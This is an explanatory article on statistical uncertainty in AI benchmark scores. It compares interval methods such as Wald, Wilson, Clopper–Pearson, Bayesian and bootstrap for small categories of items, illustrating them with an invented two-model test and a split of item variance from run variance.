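# Confidence intervals and item counts for AI benchmark accuracy, and what small categories can show about skill gaps

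## Why a benchmark score is an estimate

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that developers and outside testers use to measure what an AI model can do. The score is usually the percentage of questions the model answered correctly. Readers often also compare models on parts of a benchmark to see which is stronger at algebra or chemistry, for example. Interpreting overall scores and these comparisons requires some statistics, because a score depends on which questions happened to be on the test as well as on the model.

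An item is one question or task in a benchmark. *Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is joint guidance from a group of governments and the European Union. It uses "item" in this sense and notes that some people call an item a "sample". This can be confusing because in statistics a sample is the whole set of items. In the simplest case, a model gets 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it gets k of n items right, its observed accuracy is k/n, where n is the item count.

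A category is a labelled subset of a benchmark's items, and the label usually names a skill. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language education, has 1,000 tasks across 12 competencies, or about 83 per competency on average. Nobody can observe a skill such as mathematical reasoning directly, so the items in the category stand in for it.

### Items as a sample

Suppose a chemistry category has 30 items, 20 on balancing equations and 10 on naming compounds. A model that balances equations correctly 90% of the time and names compounds correctly 50% of the time should get about 18 + 5 = 23 items right. If the category had 15 items of each type instead, the same model should get about 21. Even with a fixed mix of topics, some sets of 15 naming questions will contain more compounds the model knows than others.

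Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, turns this observation into a method by treating a benchmark's items as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of possible items. The benchmark score is then an estimate of the model's average score over that whole population. *L2-Bench* rests on the same assumption, with its 1,000 tasks as a draw from a hypothetical population of language-education tasks. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluation results, describes evaluations in general as experiments whose results are noisy estimates of a population quantity.

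Treating a benchmark's items as a random sample from a larger population is a simplification, because benchmark authors write or collect items and rarely draw them at random from a list. But a second team with the same instructions would have produced different items, and the assumption makes it possible to calculate how much the score might have differed. Unless stated otherwise, true accuracy means the share of all items of the same kind that the model would get right. *New Report*, a 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this "generalized accuracy", as distinct from accuracy on the fixed items of one benchmark.

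### The binomial distribution

How far can the observed accuracy stray from the true one? Take a model with a true accuracy of 70% and a test of only five items. The chance that it gets the first four right and the last one wrong is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, or about 0.072. The single wrong answer could equally well fall on any of the five items, so the chance of exactly four right answers is 5 × 0.072 = 0.36. The same reasoning gives the chance of every other count:

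| Right answers out of 5 | Observed accuracy | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.002 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.028 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.132 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.309 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.360 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.168 |

This is a binomial distribution. In general, a model with true accuracy p gets exactly k of n items right with probability

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n items are the right ones.

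A model with a true accuracy of 70% cannot score exactly 70% on five items, and it scores 60% or less 47% of the time. If two such models each took a fresh set of five items, they would tie in only 27% of cases, and in the rest one would look better by at least 20 percentage points. Scores vary less with more items. On 30 items, a model with a true accuracy of 70% still gets 18 or fewer right (60%) about 16% of the time, and 24 or more right (80%) about as often. On 500 items, it practically never scores as low as 60%.

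The binomial formula holds even when items differ in difficulty, because each randomly drawn item has the same probability p of being one the model gets right. It does require independence, meaning that once p is known, the result on one item does not help predict the result on another. Several questions about one reading passage are not independent, so the formula usually understates the spread.

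### The standard error

For most purposes, the standard error is enough to describe the spread. It is the standard deviation of an estimate over repeated samples, or roughly how far a score typically lands from the true accuracy when someone draws a new set of items each time.

It follows from the score on a single item. That score is 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, so its average is p. The squared distance from the average is (1 − p)² for a right answer and p² for a wrong one. Weighting each by its probability gives the variance:

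p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Variances of independent scores add up, so the number of right answers on n items has variance np(1 − p) and standard deviation √(np(1 − p)). Accuracy is that number divided by n, which leaves

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

For a model with a true accuracy of 70% the formula gives these values:

| Items | Standard deviation of the number right | Standard error of the accuracy |
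|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 20.5 points |
| 30 | 2.5 | 8.4 points |
| 120 | 5.0 | 4.2 points |
| 500 | 10.2 | 2.0 points |
| 2,000 | 20.5 | 1.0 point |

The middle column shows why precision grows so slowly. Lucky and unlucky items partly cancel, so when the item count quadruples, the chance error in the number of right answers only doubles. Dividing twice the error by four times the items gives half the error per item. Halving a standard error therefore takes four times the items, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times. Miller lists 5,000 items for the mathematics benchmark MATH and 164 for the programming benchmark HumanEval. MATH has about thirty times as many items, but at equal accuracy its standard error is only about five and a half times smaller.

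The mathematician Abraham de Moivre published the square-root rule in 1730. In *The Most Dangerous Equation*, Wainer illustrates the effect of ignoring it with officials in 1150 who tested minted coins by weighing them in batches of perhaps 100 and allowed the total weight to deviate by 1/400. This allowance grew in proportion to the number of coins, but chance variation in the total weight grew only with the square root of that number, so a tolerance that suited one coin was ten times too large for a batch of 100.

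The value of p matters less than the item count. With 30 items, the standard error is largest at p = 50%, where it is 9.1 points, and is still 5.5 points at p = 90%. Because p is unknown, analysts use the observed accuracy instead. When items can receive scores other than 0 and 1, they divide the standard deviation of the item scores by √n. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a benchmark that compares human and machine reasoning, has 37 questions and a standard deviation of 0.89 per question, so its reported standard error is 0.89/√37, or about 0.15.

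### Confidence intervals and credible intervals

A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. The simplest 95% interval, which Miller recommends for large benchmarks, extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed accuracy. Better formulas exist for small item counts and extreme scores. The number 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, the bell curve that the binomial approaches as n grows, because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. With 500 items and a true accuracy of 70%, the observed accuracy is within 4 points of 70% in about 95% of draws. A range of 4 points on either side of the observed accuracy therefore contains the true accuracy in those draws and misses it in the other 5% or so.

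The 95% thus describes the procedure for making intervals. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard definition: an X% confidence interval comes from a procedure that, over repeated sampling, has an X% probability of producing a range that contains the true value, whatever that value is. The share of ranges that contain the true value is called the procedure's coverage. The repetitions can involve different benchmarks and models, so an analyst who computes valid 95% intervals for a thousand unrelated scores can expect about 950 to contain the true accuracy, without knowing which.

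Once a test is over, the endpoints of its 95% confidence interval, say 66% and 74%, are fixed. The true accuracy is fixed too, so the interval either contains it or misses it. The definition of a confidence interval therefore doesn't support the conclusion that this particular interval has a 95% probability of containing the true accuracy. Morey and colleagues call this inference the "fundamental confidence fallacy" and illustrate it with a deliberately silly procedure. An analyst takes two measurements of a continuous quantity. If the first is larger than the second, the analyst reports an interval that contains every number, and otherwise an interval that contains none. The procedure captures the true value exactly half the time, so it is a valid 50% confidence procedure, yet anyone who looks at the interval knows for certain whether it contains the true value.

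A model that gets five out of five benchmark items right has an observed accuracy of 100%, and the simple formula gives it a standard error of zero and a confidence interval with no width. This does not justify being 95% sure that the model never makes a mistake, because a model with a true accuracy of 70% would get all five right in 17% of draws of five items.

Misreadings of confidence intervals are very common. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals interpret statistical results. In one study, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a confidence interval, and only about 2% recognized all six as false. Experience made no meaningful difference. A repeat result has about an 83% chance of falling inside the first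 95% interval, not the 95% chance that many people expect, because the repeat has its own sampling error. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error √2 times as large as that of one score, so the interval extends only 1.96/√2, or about 1.39, of these larger standard errors to either side.

Statisticians disagree about how to interpret a single confidence interval. Some of the researchers in the review defended the view that a 95% interval has a 95% probability of containing the true accuracy, a reading that Lytsy and colleagues reject. Support has grown for the more modest reading that the interval contains the true accuracies reasonably compatible with the observed count. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) derives this reading from significance tests. A test measures how surprising the data would be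 if the true accuracy had a given value, and the 95% interval contains the values that a test at the 5% level would not reject. Both readings depend on the assumptions behind the calculation, which Greenland and colleagues say include how analysts choose which results to present. An interval for a category chosen because its score looked striking therefore does not have its nominal 95% coverage.

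Anyone who wants a probability for the true accuracy needs Bayesian statistics. The analyst starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the values the true accuracy might have, set before seeing the test results. The analyst then uses the observed count of correct answers to update the prior, raising the probability of values that make that count likely and lowering the probability of those that make it unlikely. A 95% credible interval is a range that holds 95% of the updated probability. Given the prior and the model of the data, the true accuracy has a 95% probability of lying in this range.

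A drawback of credible intervals is that they depend on the prior, especially when there are few items. Suppose a model gets four out of five items right. An analyst who considers every accuracy from 0% to 100% equally likely beforehand gets a 95% credible interval from 36% to 96%. Another analyst, who has seen the model on similar tests, starts with a prior centred on 70% that carries as much weight as about twenty items, and gets an interval from 53% to 87%. With several hundred items, the two intervals would be close to each other and to the ordinary confidence interval.

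### An invented test

In a made-up example to illustrate the methods, two models, A and B, take the same test of 500 items in ten categories. Model A gets 365 items right, an observed accuracy of 73%, and model B gets 335 right, or 67%. By the formula above, A's standard error is √(0.73 × 0.27/500), or 2.0 percentage points, and B's is 2.1. Leaderboards typically leave out standard errors, as *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, points out.

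One of the ten categories is algebra, with 30 items. Here A gets 24 right (80%) and B gets 18 right (60%). Because both models answered the same questions, it is also possible to count how often they succeeded or failed together:

| | Algebra | Other nine categories | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 15 | 282 | 297 |
| Only A right | 9 | 59 | 68 |
| Only B right | 3 | 35 | 38 |
| Neither right | 3 | 94 | 97 |
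| Items | 30 | 470 | 500 |

Model A leads by 6 points on the whole test and by 20 points in algebra, where the lead amounts to six items. Someone choosing a model for algebra homework would probably pick A because of the algebra result, and a developer might announce that A is especially good at algebra. Are these results enough to show that?

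## How to compute an interval for one accuracy

In algebra, model A got 24 of the 30 items right and model B got 18. Several formulas give an interval around such a score. All of them assume the binomial distribution and use only the number of right answers k and the item count n. For 24 out of 30, their limits differ by up to four percentage points. For 30 out of 30, some give an interval with zero width.

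In the formulas, p̂ ("p-hat") is the observed accuracy k/n, p is the true accuracy, and z is 1.96, the number of standard errors for a 95% interval. For a 90% interval z is 1.645, and for a 99% interval it is 2.576.

### The normal approximation

Written as a formula, the simplest interval is

p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

Statisticians call it the Wald interval, after a general test by Abraham Wald. Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, trace the much older formula to Laplace in 1812. For model A, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/30), or 7.3 percentage points, and the interval runs from 65.7% to 94.3%. For model B, it runs from 42.5% to 77.5%.

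The formula uses two approximations. It replaces the binomial distribution with a normal one, and it calculates the standard error as if the observed accuracy were the true one. With 30 items, the second approximation makes A's Wald interval exclude 65% and include 94%, even though A's score would be more surprising from a model with a true accuracy of 94%. Such a model would get 24 or fewer items right only 0.8% of the time, while a model with a true accuracy of 65% would get 24 or more right about 5.9% of the time.

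This happens because scores spread less when the true accuracy is close to 100%. The standard error is 8.7 points for the 65% model and 4.3 points for the 94% model, but the Wald interval uses a standard error of 7.3 points in both directions, so it doesn't extend far enough towards 50% and extends too far towards 100%. It can even go past 100%. For example, a model with 28 right answers out of 30 gets an interval from 84% to 102%.

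### The Wilson interval

The American statistician Edwin Wilson found a better way to use the normal approximation. Wilson (1927), in *Probable Inference, the Law of Succession, and Statistical Inference*, gave each candidate for the true accuracy its own standard error. An analyst can picture going through every possible value of p from 0% to 100% and keeping those for which the observed accuracy is at most z standard errors away:

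|p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n).

For model A, a candidate true accuracy of 65% is 15 points below the observed 80%. That is 1.7 standard errors, calculated at 65%, so the Wilson interval includes it. A candidate of 94% is only 14 points above the observed accuracy, but that is 3.2 standard errors, calculated at 94%, so the interval excludes it. The interval contains every candidate that a significance test at the 5% level would not reject.

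There is no need to try the candidates one by one. At the two ends of the interval, the distance is exactly z standard errors. Squaring both sides and collecting the terms gives a quadratic equation in p:

(n + z²)p² − (2k + z²)p + k²/n = 0.

For 24 out of 30, this is 33.84p² − 51.84p + 19.2 = 0, and its two solutions are 62.7% and 90.5%. The general solution is

(k + z²/2 ± z√(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²).

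For model B, it gives 42.3% to 75.4%.

The midpoint of the interval is (k + z²/2)/(n + z²), which is closer to 50% than the observed accuracy. Agresti and Coull describe it as a weighted average of the observed accuracy, with weight n, and 50%, with weight z², or about 4. With 30 items, Model A's midpoint is 76.6%, more than three points below its observed accuracy. With 500 items and the same observed accuracy, the difference would be about a quarter of a point.

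The Wilson interval is also slightly narrower here, at 27.8 points compared with 28.6 for the Wald interval. Agresti and Coull show that it is narrower whenever the observed accuracy is between 15% and 85%. In that range, the Wald interval's main problem is where it is centered, so widening it would be an inefficient fix.

### The Agresti–Coull interval

For a 95% interval, z²/2 is 1.92 and z² is 3.84, so the midpoint of the Wilson interval is very close to (k + 2)/(n + 4), the accuracy the model would have with two more right answers and two more wrong ones. Agresti and Coull turned this into a rule that students can remember, of adding two successes and two failures and then using the Wald formula. Model A's 24 out of 30 becomes 26 out of 34, with an interval from 62.2% to 90.7%. Model B's 18 out of 30 becomes 20 out of 34, with an interval from 42.3% to 75.4%. Wilson had already mentioned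 (k + 2)/(n + 4) as a reasonable estimate of a proportion.

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002), in *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions*, found that the Agresti–Coull interval was the longest, on average, of the alternatives to the Wald interval that they compared. The difference can be 2 to 4 percentage points with up to about 20 items, but it hardly matters with more than 40. The Agresti–Coull interval is simple enough to compute on a pocket calculator, which makes it handy for checking a published score.

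### The Clopper–Pearson interval

A computer can also add up binomial probabilities directly, without using the normal distribution. *The use of confidence or fiducial limits* (Clopper and Pearson, 1934) describes this method and includes charts from which readers could take the limits. The lower limit is the true accuracy at which a score of k or more would have a probability of exactly 2.5%. The upper limit is the true accuracy at which a score of k or less would have that probability. The limits are 61.4% and 92.3% for model A, and 40.6% and 77.3% for model B.

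Many textbooks call the Clopper–Pearson interval "exact". Whatever the true accuracy is, at least 95% of repetitions produce an interval that contains it. The actual share is usually higher than 95% because a score is a whole number. For example, a model with a true accuracy of 70% on 30 items gets 15 or fewer right in 1.7% of repetitions and 27 or more in 0.9%. The interval misses 70% in those cases, so it contains the true accuracy 97.4% of the time. If it also missed 70% at a score of 16, the lower tail would grow to 4.0%, above the 2.5% allowed in each tail. Missing at 26 would raise the upper tail to 3.0%, which is also too high.

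The mid-P interval is a compromise that counts only half the probability of the observed score when adding up each tail. This removes most of the excess width, but the interval loses its strict coverage guarantee. Agresti and Coull consider it reasonable, especially when the true accuracy may be very close to 0% or 100%.

### Bayesian intervals

For a Bayesian analyst whose prior makes every accuracy from 0% to 100% equally likely, updating is simple. The probability of the observed count is proportional to p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), and multiplying by a flat prior does not change its shape. The result is a beta distribution, a standard family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1:

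Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k).

The 95% credible interval cuts off 2.5% of this distribution at each end. Model A's distribution is Beta(25, 7), which gives an interval of 62.5% to 90.4%. Model B's is Beta(19, 13), which gives 42.2% to 75.5%. These limits are almost the same as Wilson's.

The Jeffreys interval uses another prior, Beta(½, ½), which gives more weight to accuracies near 0% and 100%. The updated distribution is Beta(k + ½, n − k + ½). *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) tabulates the interval's limits, which are 63.3% to 91.2% for model A and 42.2% to 76.0% for model B.

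The Jeffreys interval comes from Bayesian reasoning, but it also works well as an ordinary confidence interval. Brown and colleagues explain this by relating it to the Clopper–Pearson interval. The Jeffreys upper limit is the Clopper–Pearson upper limit calculated with half a correct answer fewer, and the Jeffreys lower limit is the Clopper–Pearson lower limit calculated with half a correct answer more. The Jeffreys interval therefore always lies inside the Clopper–Pearson interval and is very close to the mid-P interval.

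### The bootstrap

The bootstrap computes an interval from repeated random draws of the test results instead of a formula. For model A, a computer draws 30 results with replacement from the 30 algebra results, so some items appear several times and others not at all. It computes the accuracy in this resample and repeats the process perhaps 10,000 times. In the simplest version, the percentile bootstrap, the interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of these accuracies.

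When items are scored right or wrong, resampling them is equivalent to drawing from a binomial distribution whose true accuracy is the observed accuracy. The percentile bootstrap therefore has the same fault as the Wald interval: it uses the spread that scores would have if the true accuracy were exactly 80%. Its limits also move in steps of one item. Model A's upper limit is 28 out of 30, or 93.3%. Its lower limit should be 19 out of 30, or 63.3%, but the tail probability is so close to 2.5% that about a third of runs with 10,000 resamples would give 20 out of 30, or 66.7%.

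With 15 items and a true accuracy of 90%, the percentile bootstrap interval contains the true accuracy only 78% of the time, compared with 94% for the Wilson interval. Most of the bootstrap's misses happen when the model answers every item correctly, which it does 21% of the time.

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or estimator is complicated. For a simple proportion of correct answers, the bootstrap has no advantage over the formulas above.

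### Perfect scores and the rule of three

Suppose another model gets all 30 algebra items right. The Wald interval then has no width, as with five out of five, and neither does the bootstrap interval, because every resample is perfect too. The other methods give sensible answers:

| Method | 24 of 30 right | 18 of 30 right | 30 of 30 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 65.7–94.3% | 42.5–77.5% | 100–100% |
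| Wilson | 62.7–90.5% | 42.3–75.4% | 88.6–100% |
| Agresti–Coull | 62.2–90.7% | 42.3–75.4% | 86.2–100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 61.4–92.3% | 40.6–77.3% | 88.4–100% |
| Bayesian, flat prior | 62.5–90.4% | 42.2–75.5% | 88.8–99.9% |
| Jeffreys | 63.3–91.2% | 42.2–76.0% | 92.0–100% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 63.3–93.3% | 43.3–76.7% | 100–100% |

The Agresti–Coull interval for a perfect score ends at 102%, so analysts cut it off at 100%. The Bayesian interval with a flat prior stops just short of 100% because it leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end, which makes little sense after a perfect score. An analyst can leave out all 5% at the lower end instead. The Jeffreys interval starts at 92.0%, higher than the others, because its prior gives extra weight to accuracies near 100%. Brown and colleagues consider this limit too high and suggest replacing it with the Clopper–Pearson limit of 88.4%.

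For a score of 0 out of 30, the Wald interval runs from 0% to 0%, and the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 11.4%.

For perfect scores there is also a shortcut, the rule of three. A model with error rate e gets n independent items right with probability (1 − e)^n. The largest error rate at which a perfect score still has a 5% chance is the solution of (1 − e)^n = 0.05. For small e, the logarithm of 1 − e is about −e, so e is about −ln(0.05)/n. Since −ln(0.05) is 2.996, this gives an upper limit of

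3/n.

After 30 right answers out of 30, the 95% upper limit for the error rate is therefore about 10% (the exact value is 9.5%). To lower the limit to 1%, a model has to answer about 300 items without a mistake, and to lower it to 0.1%, about 3,000. The rule also applies to scores of zero, so a model that fails all 30 items has an upper limit of about 10% for its true accuracy.

The rule of three is one-sided, so it puts the whole 5% in one tail, whereas a two-sided interval puts 2.5% in each. The two-sided version is 3.69/n (Agresti and Coull), which is why the Clopper–Pearson limit in the table corresponds to an error rate of 11.6% rather than 9.5%. The approximation also breaks down for tiny categories. If a model fails both items in a category of two, 3/n is 150%, while the exact one-sided upper limit for the true accuracy is 78%.

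### Coverage and why it jumps

Analysts usually judge these methods by their coverage, which can be calculated without simulation. For a given n and p, the analyst computes the interval for every possible score, selects the scores whose interval contains p, and adds up the binomial probabilities of those scores.

For example, with five items and a true accuracy of 70%, the Wald intervals for two, three and four right answers contain 70%. Those scores have probabilities of 0.132, 0.309 and 0.360, so the coverage is 80%. The Wilson interval also contains 70% when all five answers are right, which brings its coverage to 97%. Neither is exactly 95%, as expected with only six possible scores.

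Coverage can jump when the true accuracy changes slightly. On 30 items, the Wald interval for 27 right answers starts at 79.26%, so it contains a true accuracy of 79.3% but not 79.2%. At either accuracy, a score of 27 has a probability of nearly 7%. Because that score's interval misses 79.2%, coverage falls from 95.1% at 79.3% to 88.4% at 79.2%, and the rate of misses more than doubles.

Adding items does not always improve the Wald interval's coverage. Brown and colleagues calculated that at a true accuracy of 50%, the interval contains the true value 95.1% of the time with 17 items, but 90.4% with 18 and still only 91.9% with 40. The drop is larger at an error rate of 0.5%, which is realistic for a strong model on an easy benchmark. Coverage is then 94.5% with 591 items and 79.2% with 592. A model with this error rate makes exactly one error about 15% of the time. After one error, the interval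 for the error rate ends just above 0.5% with 591 items but just below it with 592, so it misses the true rate.

The Wald interval can be unreliable even when it meets a common textbook rule, which requires the expected numbers of right and wrong answers to both be at least 5, or at least 10. Brown and colleagues show that coverage can drop to 92.6% or lower in large samples when both numbers are at least 10, and to 87.5% when the threshold is 5. The rule also depends on the true accuracy, which the analyst doesn't know.

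Because coverage at any single accuracy depends so much on luck, averages are more informative. Agresti and Coull averaged the coverage of nominal 95% intervals over all true accuracies from 0% to 100%, giving each the same weight:

| Items | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64.1% | 95.5% | 99.0% |
| 15 | 81.9% | 95.3% | 98.0% |
| 30 | 87.5% | 95.2% | 97.3% |
| 50 | 90.1% | 95.2% | 96.9% |
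| 100 | 92.2% | 95.1% | 96.5% |

A 95% interval should miss the true accuracy 5% of the time. On 30 items, the Wald interval misses it two and a half times that often, and the Clopper–Pearson interval about half that often. The Wilson interval contains the true accuracy close to 95% of the time even with five items.

The Wilson interval is less reliable near 0% and 100%. After 99 right answers out of 100, its upper limit is 99.82%. If the true accuracy is slightly higher, the interval contains it only after a perfect score, which has about an 84% chance. With 100 items, Agresti and Coull found coverage below 90% for only 0.2% of possible true accuracies. This is reassuring if all accuracies are equally likely, but less so for a benchmark that the best models have nearly solved, where many true accuracies may lie in this region. The Clopper–Pearson or mid-P interval is safer there.

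The Wald interval does far worse when accuracy is close to 100%. A model with a true accuracy of 98% gets all 30 items right 55% of the time. Each time, the Wald interval shrinks to the single point 100% and misses the true accuracy, so its coverage is only 45%. The Wilson interval's coverage here is 98%.

### Simulations for AI evaluations

Statisticians had settled most of this by about 2001, but evaluators of language models mostly kept using the normal approximation when they reported intervals at all. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested whether this does harm on small benchmarks. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation for large samples.

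They simulated models whose true accuracies they knew. In the simplest experiment, they drew 100 true accuracies at random, with every value from 0% to 100% equally likely. For each one, they generated 200 sets of right and wrong answers for tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. This gave 80,000 test results, and they repeated the experiment five times with new random numbers. They then computed Wald, bootstrap, Wilson, Clopper–Pearson and Bayesian intervals for each result, at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy.

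The Wald and bootstrap intervals contained the true accuracy less often than their stated levels. Even with 100 items, the 95% Wald interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, close to the 92.2% that Agresti and Coull had calculated for the same situation. The Wald and bootstrap intervals were also wider than necessary for the coverage they achieved. The coverage of the Wilson interval and the Bayesian interval with a flat prior stayed close to the stated level at every test size, and the Clopper–Pearson interval was too wide.

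The Bayesian interval did well partly because the main experiment drew true accuracies from the same flat distribution that the interval used as a prior. When the two match, a 95% credible interval must contain the true accuracy in 95% of cases on average. The Wilson interval had no such advantage, so its result in the main experiment is more convincing. Bowyer and colleagues also ran versions with other distributions of true accuracies.

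The problem also occurs with real models. On a benchmark of 20 questions about using software tools, some Wald intervals extended above 100% and others had zero width.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran a broader comparison to choose the default methods for a software package, evalstats. One part used artificial data from many distributions, including deliberately difficult ones. In the other, Arawjo repeatedly drew small random subsets of real benchmark results and treated each subset as a small test. Each comparison of intervals around a single score used 2,000 repetitions. Arawjo compared the methods on average coverage, the worst coverage in any scenario, and a combined measure that penalizes both wide intervals and misses.

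For tests of 15 to 100 right-or-wrong items, Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval. Bootstrap intervals contained the true value less often than stated in nearly all conditions, and Arawjo strongly advises against them below 100 items. The smooth bootstrap, a variant, contained the true value as often as stated for graded scores, but its intervals became too wide as the number of items grew. These results are stronger evidence against the bootstrap than a single simulation with evenly spread accuracies, because the same weakness appeared under many conditions.

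### Which interval to use

Miller recommends the Wald interval for evaluations with a large number of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works well with thousands. They disagree about smaller tests. Miller does not name a minimum, and one of Miller's examples is HumanEval, which has 164 items. Bowyer and colleagues advise against the normal approximation below a few hundred items. They point out that hard, specialized benchmarks are often small because they are expensive to write. FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, had about 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three. Item counts also become small when evaluators report a large benchmark's results by category.

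How much the choice matters depends on the number of items and on how close the score is to 0% or 100%:

| Items | 80% right: Wald | 80% right: Wilson | 98% right: Wald | 98% right: Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 68.9–91.1% | 67.0–88.8% | 94.1–101.9% | 89.5–99.6% |
| 100 | 72.2–87.8% | 71.1–86.7% | 95.3–100.7% | 93.0–99.4% |
| 500 | 76.5–83.5% | 76.3–83.3% | 96.8–99.2% | 96.4–98.9% |
| 2,000 | 78.2–81.8% | 78.2–81.7% | 97.4–98.6% | 97.3–98.5% |

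At 80% accuracy, the Wald and Wilson intervals differ by about one point with 100 items, and with 500 the difference is too small to affect any practical decision. At 98% accuracy with 100 items, their lower limits are more than two points apart. The difference depends more on the number of errors than on the number of items. With one error in 500 items, the upper limit for the error rate is 0.6% on the Wald interval and 1.1% on the Wilson interval.

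On the invented test as a whole, where both models score far from 100%, the Wald and Wilson intervals are almost the same. Model A's Wald interval is 69.1% to 76.9%, and its Wilson interval is 68.9% to 76.7%. Model B's Wald interval is 62.9% to 71.1%, and its Wilson interval is 62.8% to 71.0%.

An older dispute is about whether a 95% interval must always have at least 95% coverage. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* was published with comments by other statisticians, several of whom insisted that it must. George Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta argued that too much coverage is better than too little, but they preferred newer exact intervals to the Clopper–Pearson interval. A computer finds these by searching for the shortest intervals that always have at least 95% coverage. With 25 items, they were at most 2.5 percentage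 points longer on average than the Jeffreys interval.

Brown and colleagues replied that the extra length could be 8% or 10% of the interval, which they did not consider negligible. They also argued that most statistical models are only approximately true, so a stated confidence level is usually approximate too. They conceded that the binomial model can be very accurate in some applications, which makes a strict guarantee more meaningful.

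Exact intervals are rarely the right choice for AI benchmarks, because their coverage guarantee holds only if the items are independent random draws. If that assumption is doubtful, the guarantee doesn't justify the wider intervals. An exception is a test where underestimating the error rate could have serious consequences, such as one that decides whether a system may run without supervision. There, a cautious upper limit for the error rate is more useful than an interval whose coverage is right on average. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) notes that exact intervals remain common in applied research, even though methodologists often consider them too conservative.

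For routine use, the Wilson interval is the best default at any item count. It has a closed formula, works for perfect scores, and does well in both the older calculations and the newer simulations. Agresti and Coull also prefer it for practical work and recommend their own rule mainly for teaching. Brown and colleagues recommend either Wilson or Jeffreys up to 40 items and the Agresti–Coull interval above that, because it is simpler and the three are nearly identical at those sizes. Simplicity is hardly a reason to switch when using a computer, because SciPy, a widely used Python library, calculates the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals with a single command.

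With very few items, the width of the interval is a bigger problem than the choice of formula. The evalstats package reports no statistics below 15 items. This is a cautious rule, since the Wilson interval has roughly the right coverage even with five. But for three right answers out of five, the Wilson interval runs from 23% to 88%. For algebra, with 30 items, it is still 28 points wide for model A and 33 points wide for model B.

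## What the interval refers to: these items, similar items, and repeated runs

Model A got 24 of 30 algebra items right, and its Wilson interval runs from 62.7% to 90.5%. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so A's score could change if it took the same 30 items again. If it took 30 new algebra items, its score could also change because some of them would be easier or harder for A. An interval that allows only for the randomness in A's answers can be much narrower than one that also allows for the change in items.

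### Two targets

A model's success probability on an item is the share of attempts that would succeed if it tried the item thousands of times. An interval can estimate the average of this probability over only the items in the test. It can also estimate the average over all items of the same kind, which is what true accuracy has meant so far.

An interval for exactly these items makes sense when people care about the items themselves. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, gives two examples, reporting performance on a published benchmark and auditing a fixed bank of items. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, mentions a driving test with published questions and a list of important open problems. Wang argues that on most benchmarks people care about the underlying ability, so the interval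 has to account for the choice of items.

The choice of target matters most for a model that gives the same answers every time. Ye describes an extreme case in which a model always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half. Its score is 50% in every run, so there is no uncertainty about its accuracy on these problems. But the model might solve more or fewer than half of a new set of 30 items, and the standard error would be 9.1 points.

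### Splitting the variance

Miller separates the two sources of variation with a standard result, the law of total variance. Let pᵢ be the model's success probability on item i. A single attempt at that item has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). If the model attempts each of n items K times and the analyst averages all the results, the variance of the score is

(variance of pᵢ between items + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / K) / n.

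The first term comes from the choice of items, and the second from the randomness of the model's answers. More runs shrink only the second. An interval for exactly these items leaves out the first term, because repeating the test would use the same items.

With one run per item, the two terms add up to the usual p(1 − p). The variance between items is the average of pᵢ² minus p², and the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is p minus the average of pᵢ². The averages of pᵢ² cancel, leaving p − p². The Wilson interval from a single run therefore already accounts for both sources of variation, so it refers to similar items and is wider than necessary for these items alone.

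For example, suppose that model A always solves 18 of the 30 algebra items, never solves 2, and solves each of the other 10 on 60% of attempts. Its average success probability is 80%, so the total variance per item is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The ten uncertain items have a within-item variance of 0.24 each, which comes to 0.08 when averaged over all 30 items. The remaining 0.08 is the variance between items. This gives the following standard errors:

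| Runs per item | These 30 items | Similar items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 points | 7.3 points |
| 2 | 3.7 points | 6.3 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points | 5.7 points |
| 20 | 1.2 points | 5.3 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 5.2 points |

Twenty runs would measure A's accuracy on these 30 items to within a little over 2 points. But the standard error for A's accuracy on algebra items in general would fall by less than a third compared with one run.

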